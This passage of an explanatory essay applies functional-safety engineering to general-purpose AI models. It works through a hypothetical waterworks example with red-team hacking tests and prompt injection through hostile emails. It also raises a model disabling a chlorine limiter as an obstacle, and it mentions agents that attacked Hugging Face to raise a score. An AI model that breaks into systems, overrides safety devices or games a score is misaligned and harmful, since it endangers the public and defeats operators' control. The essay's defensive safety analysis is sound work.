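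A whole system that must almost never fail is very hard to check, so engineers divide the job between independent devices. About 3,000 successful trials are enough to check a shut-off device that fails one time in 1,000. If a separate device fails one time in 100, both will fail together about one time in 100,000, as long as nothing can disable both.

The hourly rates also apply mainly to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. Software doesn't wear out, but any mistake in it is there from the start and can cause a failure whenever the right conditions occur. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 therefore regulate how people develop safety software, with stricter requirements for reviews, tests and records at higher levels. These requirements wouldn't have been enough for the Uber car in Tempe, which did much of what its designers had built it to do. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers harm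 that occurs when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for its surroundings.

### Why a general model is hard to certify

Functional safety assumes that engineers can specify what a program should do and check that it does so. A general-purpose model has no complete specification, and nobody can trace a dangerous answer to a faulty line of code. Its behaviour can change with the wording of a request or with a document it reads, and it may give different answers to the same question. For every safety integrity level above the lowest, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI even for the limited purpose of correcting faults.

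Model updates are the clearest difficulty. If a provider replaces a model every month, the operator of one pump can collect only about 730 hours of experience with each version. If no dangerous failures occur in that time, the operator can conclude only that the rate is probably below one every ten days. Experience with the previous version is still useful, but an engineer can't simply add it to the total, because the new version may have lost an ability or gained a fault.

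OpenAI has begun to borrow from these older industries. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before a large training run continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings complications that make them hard to write as rigorously as those for aviation or nuclear power.

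Governments have mostly advised operators to avoid depending on a model's reliability. In December 2025 the American agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in industrial systems. They want operators to decide first whether AI is the right tool, to test it away from live equipment, and to keep a person in charge. The plant should be able to bypass the AI and keep running safely. When a model only needs data from the plant, the agencies prefer designs that send the data out without giving the model permanent access to the plant's systems.

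An operator can follow this advice without calculating a failure rate for the model. The operator can assume the model will sometimes be wrong and make sure its errors can't do much damage. The weakest part of the advice is its reliance on people, as the Tempe and 737 MAX crashes showed. But the bypass and the limited connection work even when the person on duty isn't paying attention.

### Testing the model with its connections

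Both should be tested, because a model test can miss dangers specific to a site, and testing the site may not reveal what the model could do beyond its official role. Sharkey and colleagues' idea of reachable capabilities links the two tests, since it includes the further access a model could gain with the tools it already has. This is what the operators of a waterworks most need to know, and finding out requires examining both the model and the network.

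The EU's code of practice for developers of the largest models lists access to tools and to physical systems, including critical infrastructure, among the things that can create large-scale risk. It asks developers to test each model with tools and scaffolds that match both the model's expected use and the means of a realistic attacker. But a developer can't test every waterworks that might install its model, so operators still have to do some of the testing.

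OpenAI partly accepts that access should affect what it tests. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. At each stage, the company asks whether its protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to its safety report on Astra when it used the same model in "dots", agents that run continuously. A rule requiring tests only at a model's first release would not have covered that change.

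Developers can release models with the same level of ability in different ways. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, to a small group of vetted customers but released Astra broadly with limits on its hacking functions. Both are rated Critical. For manipulation of public opinion, OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

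Many experts also want more than one kind of test. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, reports the views of 166 experts from universities, governments, companies and civil society. In late 2024, the experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

The experts generally wanted several types of threshold, each for its own purpose. One might determine which models need a closer look, another whether a developer should add safeguards, and another whether it may release the product. The thresholds could be based on ability, training compute, estimated risk, autonomy and the setting in which people use the system. A single compute threshold got an average score of −0.53, and the experts widely agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

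Survey respondents disagreed most about whether any threshold should use compute. Those outside the private sector gave an average score of 0.79 to using compute to choose systems for further scrutiny, while those within it gave −0.17. The survey's highest score, 1.56, went to the idea that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold, and its lowest, −1.43, went to the idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds.

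Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have made thresholds seem desirable, and people who work on AI policy may like thresholds more than most people do. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026. Still, the survey is decent evidence that many specialists don't think they have to choose between model tests and system tests.

### One model, three tests

Suppose a developer has built a new general-purpose model and the waterworks wants to use it. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

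The developer tests only the model, in a sealed laboratory, and gives it good hacking tools and a mock industrial network. The model takes control of the mock plant in 12 of 100 attempts, which suggests a true success rate between 6% and 20%. This result gives the developer reason to guard the weights and restrict the model's hacking functions, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is at this waterworks.

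The waterworks installs the model in its office, with network access, to answer email and schedule repairs. The model doesn't control the pump, but hostile instructions in an email might make it attack the plant. Testers therefore put it in a copy of the real network and send it malicious emails while the utility's staff defend the system. After 300 emails, the model has never entered the industrial network.

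Each hostile email probably has less than a 1% chance of causing a break-in. But even at 1%, 50 such emails a year would give about a 40% chance of at least one break-in. More testing would be slow, and the next update might invalidate the results. The money would be better spent on a link that physically allows data to leave the industrial network but lets nothing in.

**The model with control of the pump.** A year later, the waterworks lets the model set the chlorine dose. The engineers decide that a dangerous overdose should reach the public at most once in 100,000 years. They assume that the model will request one 10 times a year. A limiter on the pump fails to block such a request one time in 1,000, and a separate chlorine sensor fails to shut off the supply one time in 100:

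10 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0001 dangerous overdoses a year

That is once every 10,000 years, ten times more often than the target allows. The waterworks could meet the target either by finding a model that makes a dangerous request only once a year or by adding another device that fails no more than one time in ten. The device would be much easier to test.

The calculation is valid only if the model can't interfere with the limiter or the sensor. If the limiter takes its settings from the same network as the pump, a model that broke into 12 imitation plants might well be able to change them. It could do this without aiming to poison anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so only to get a better score, and this model might treat the limiter as an obstacle to the dose it had calculated. If the limiter were disabled, the expected rate would rise to one dangerous overdose every ten years.

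The engineers at the waterworks therefore need the results of the developer's hacking tests, even though those tests took place in a laboratory and didn't involve a water system. They could rely less on these results by fitting a smaller pump that can't deliver a dangerous dose at any setting.
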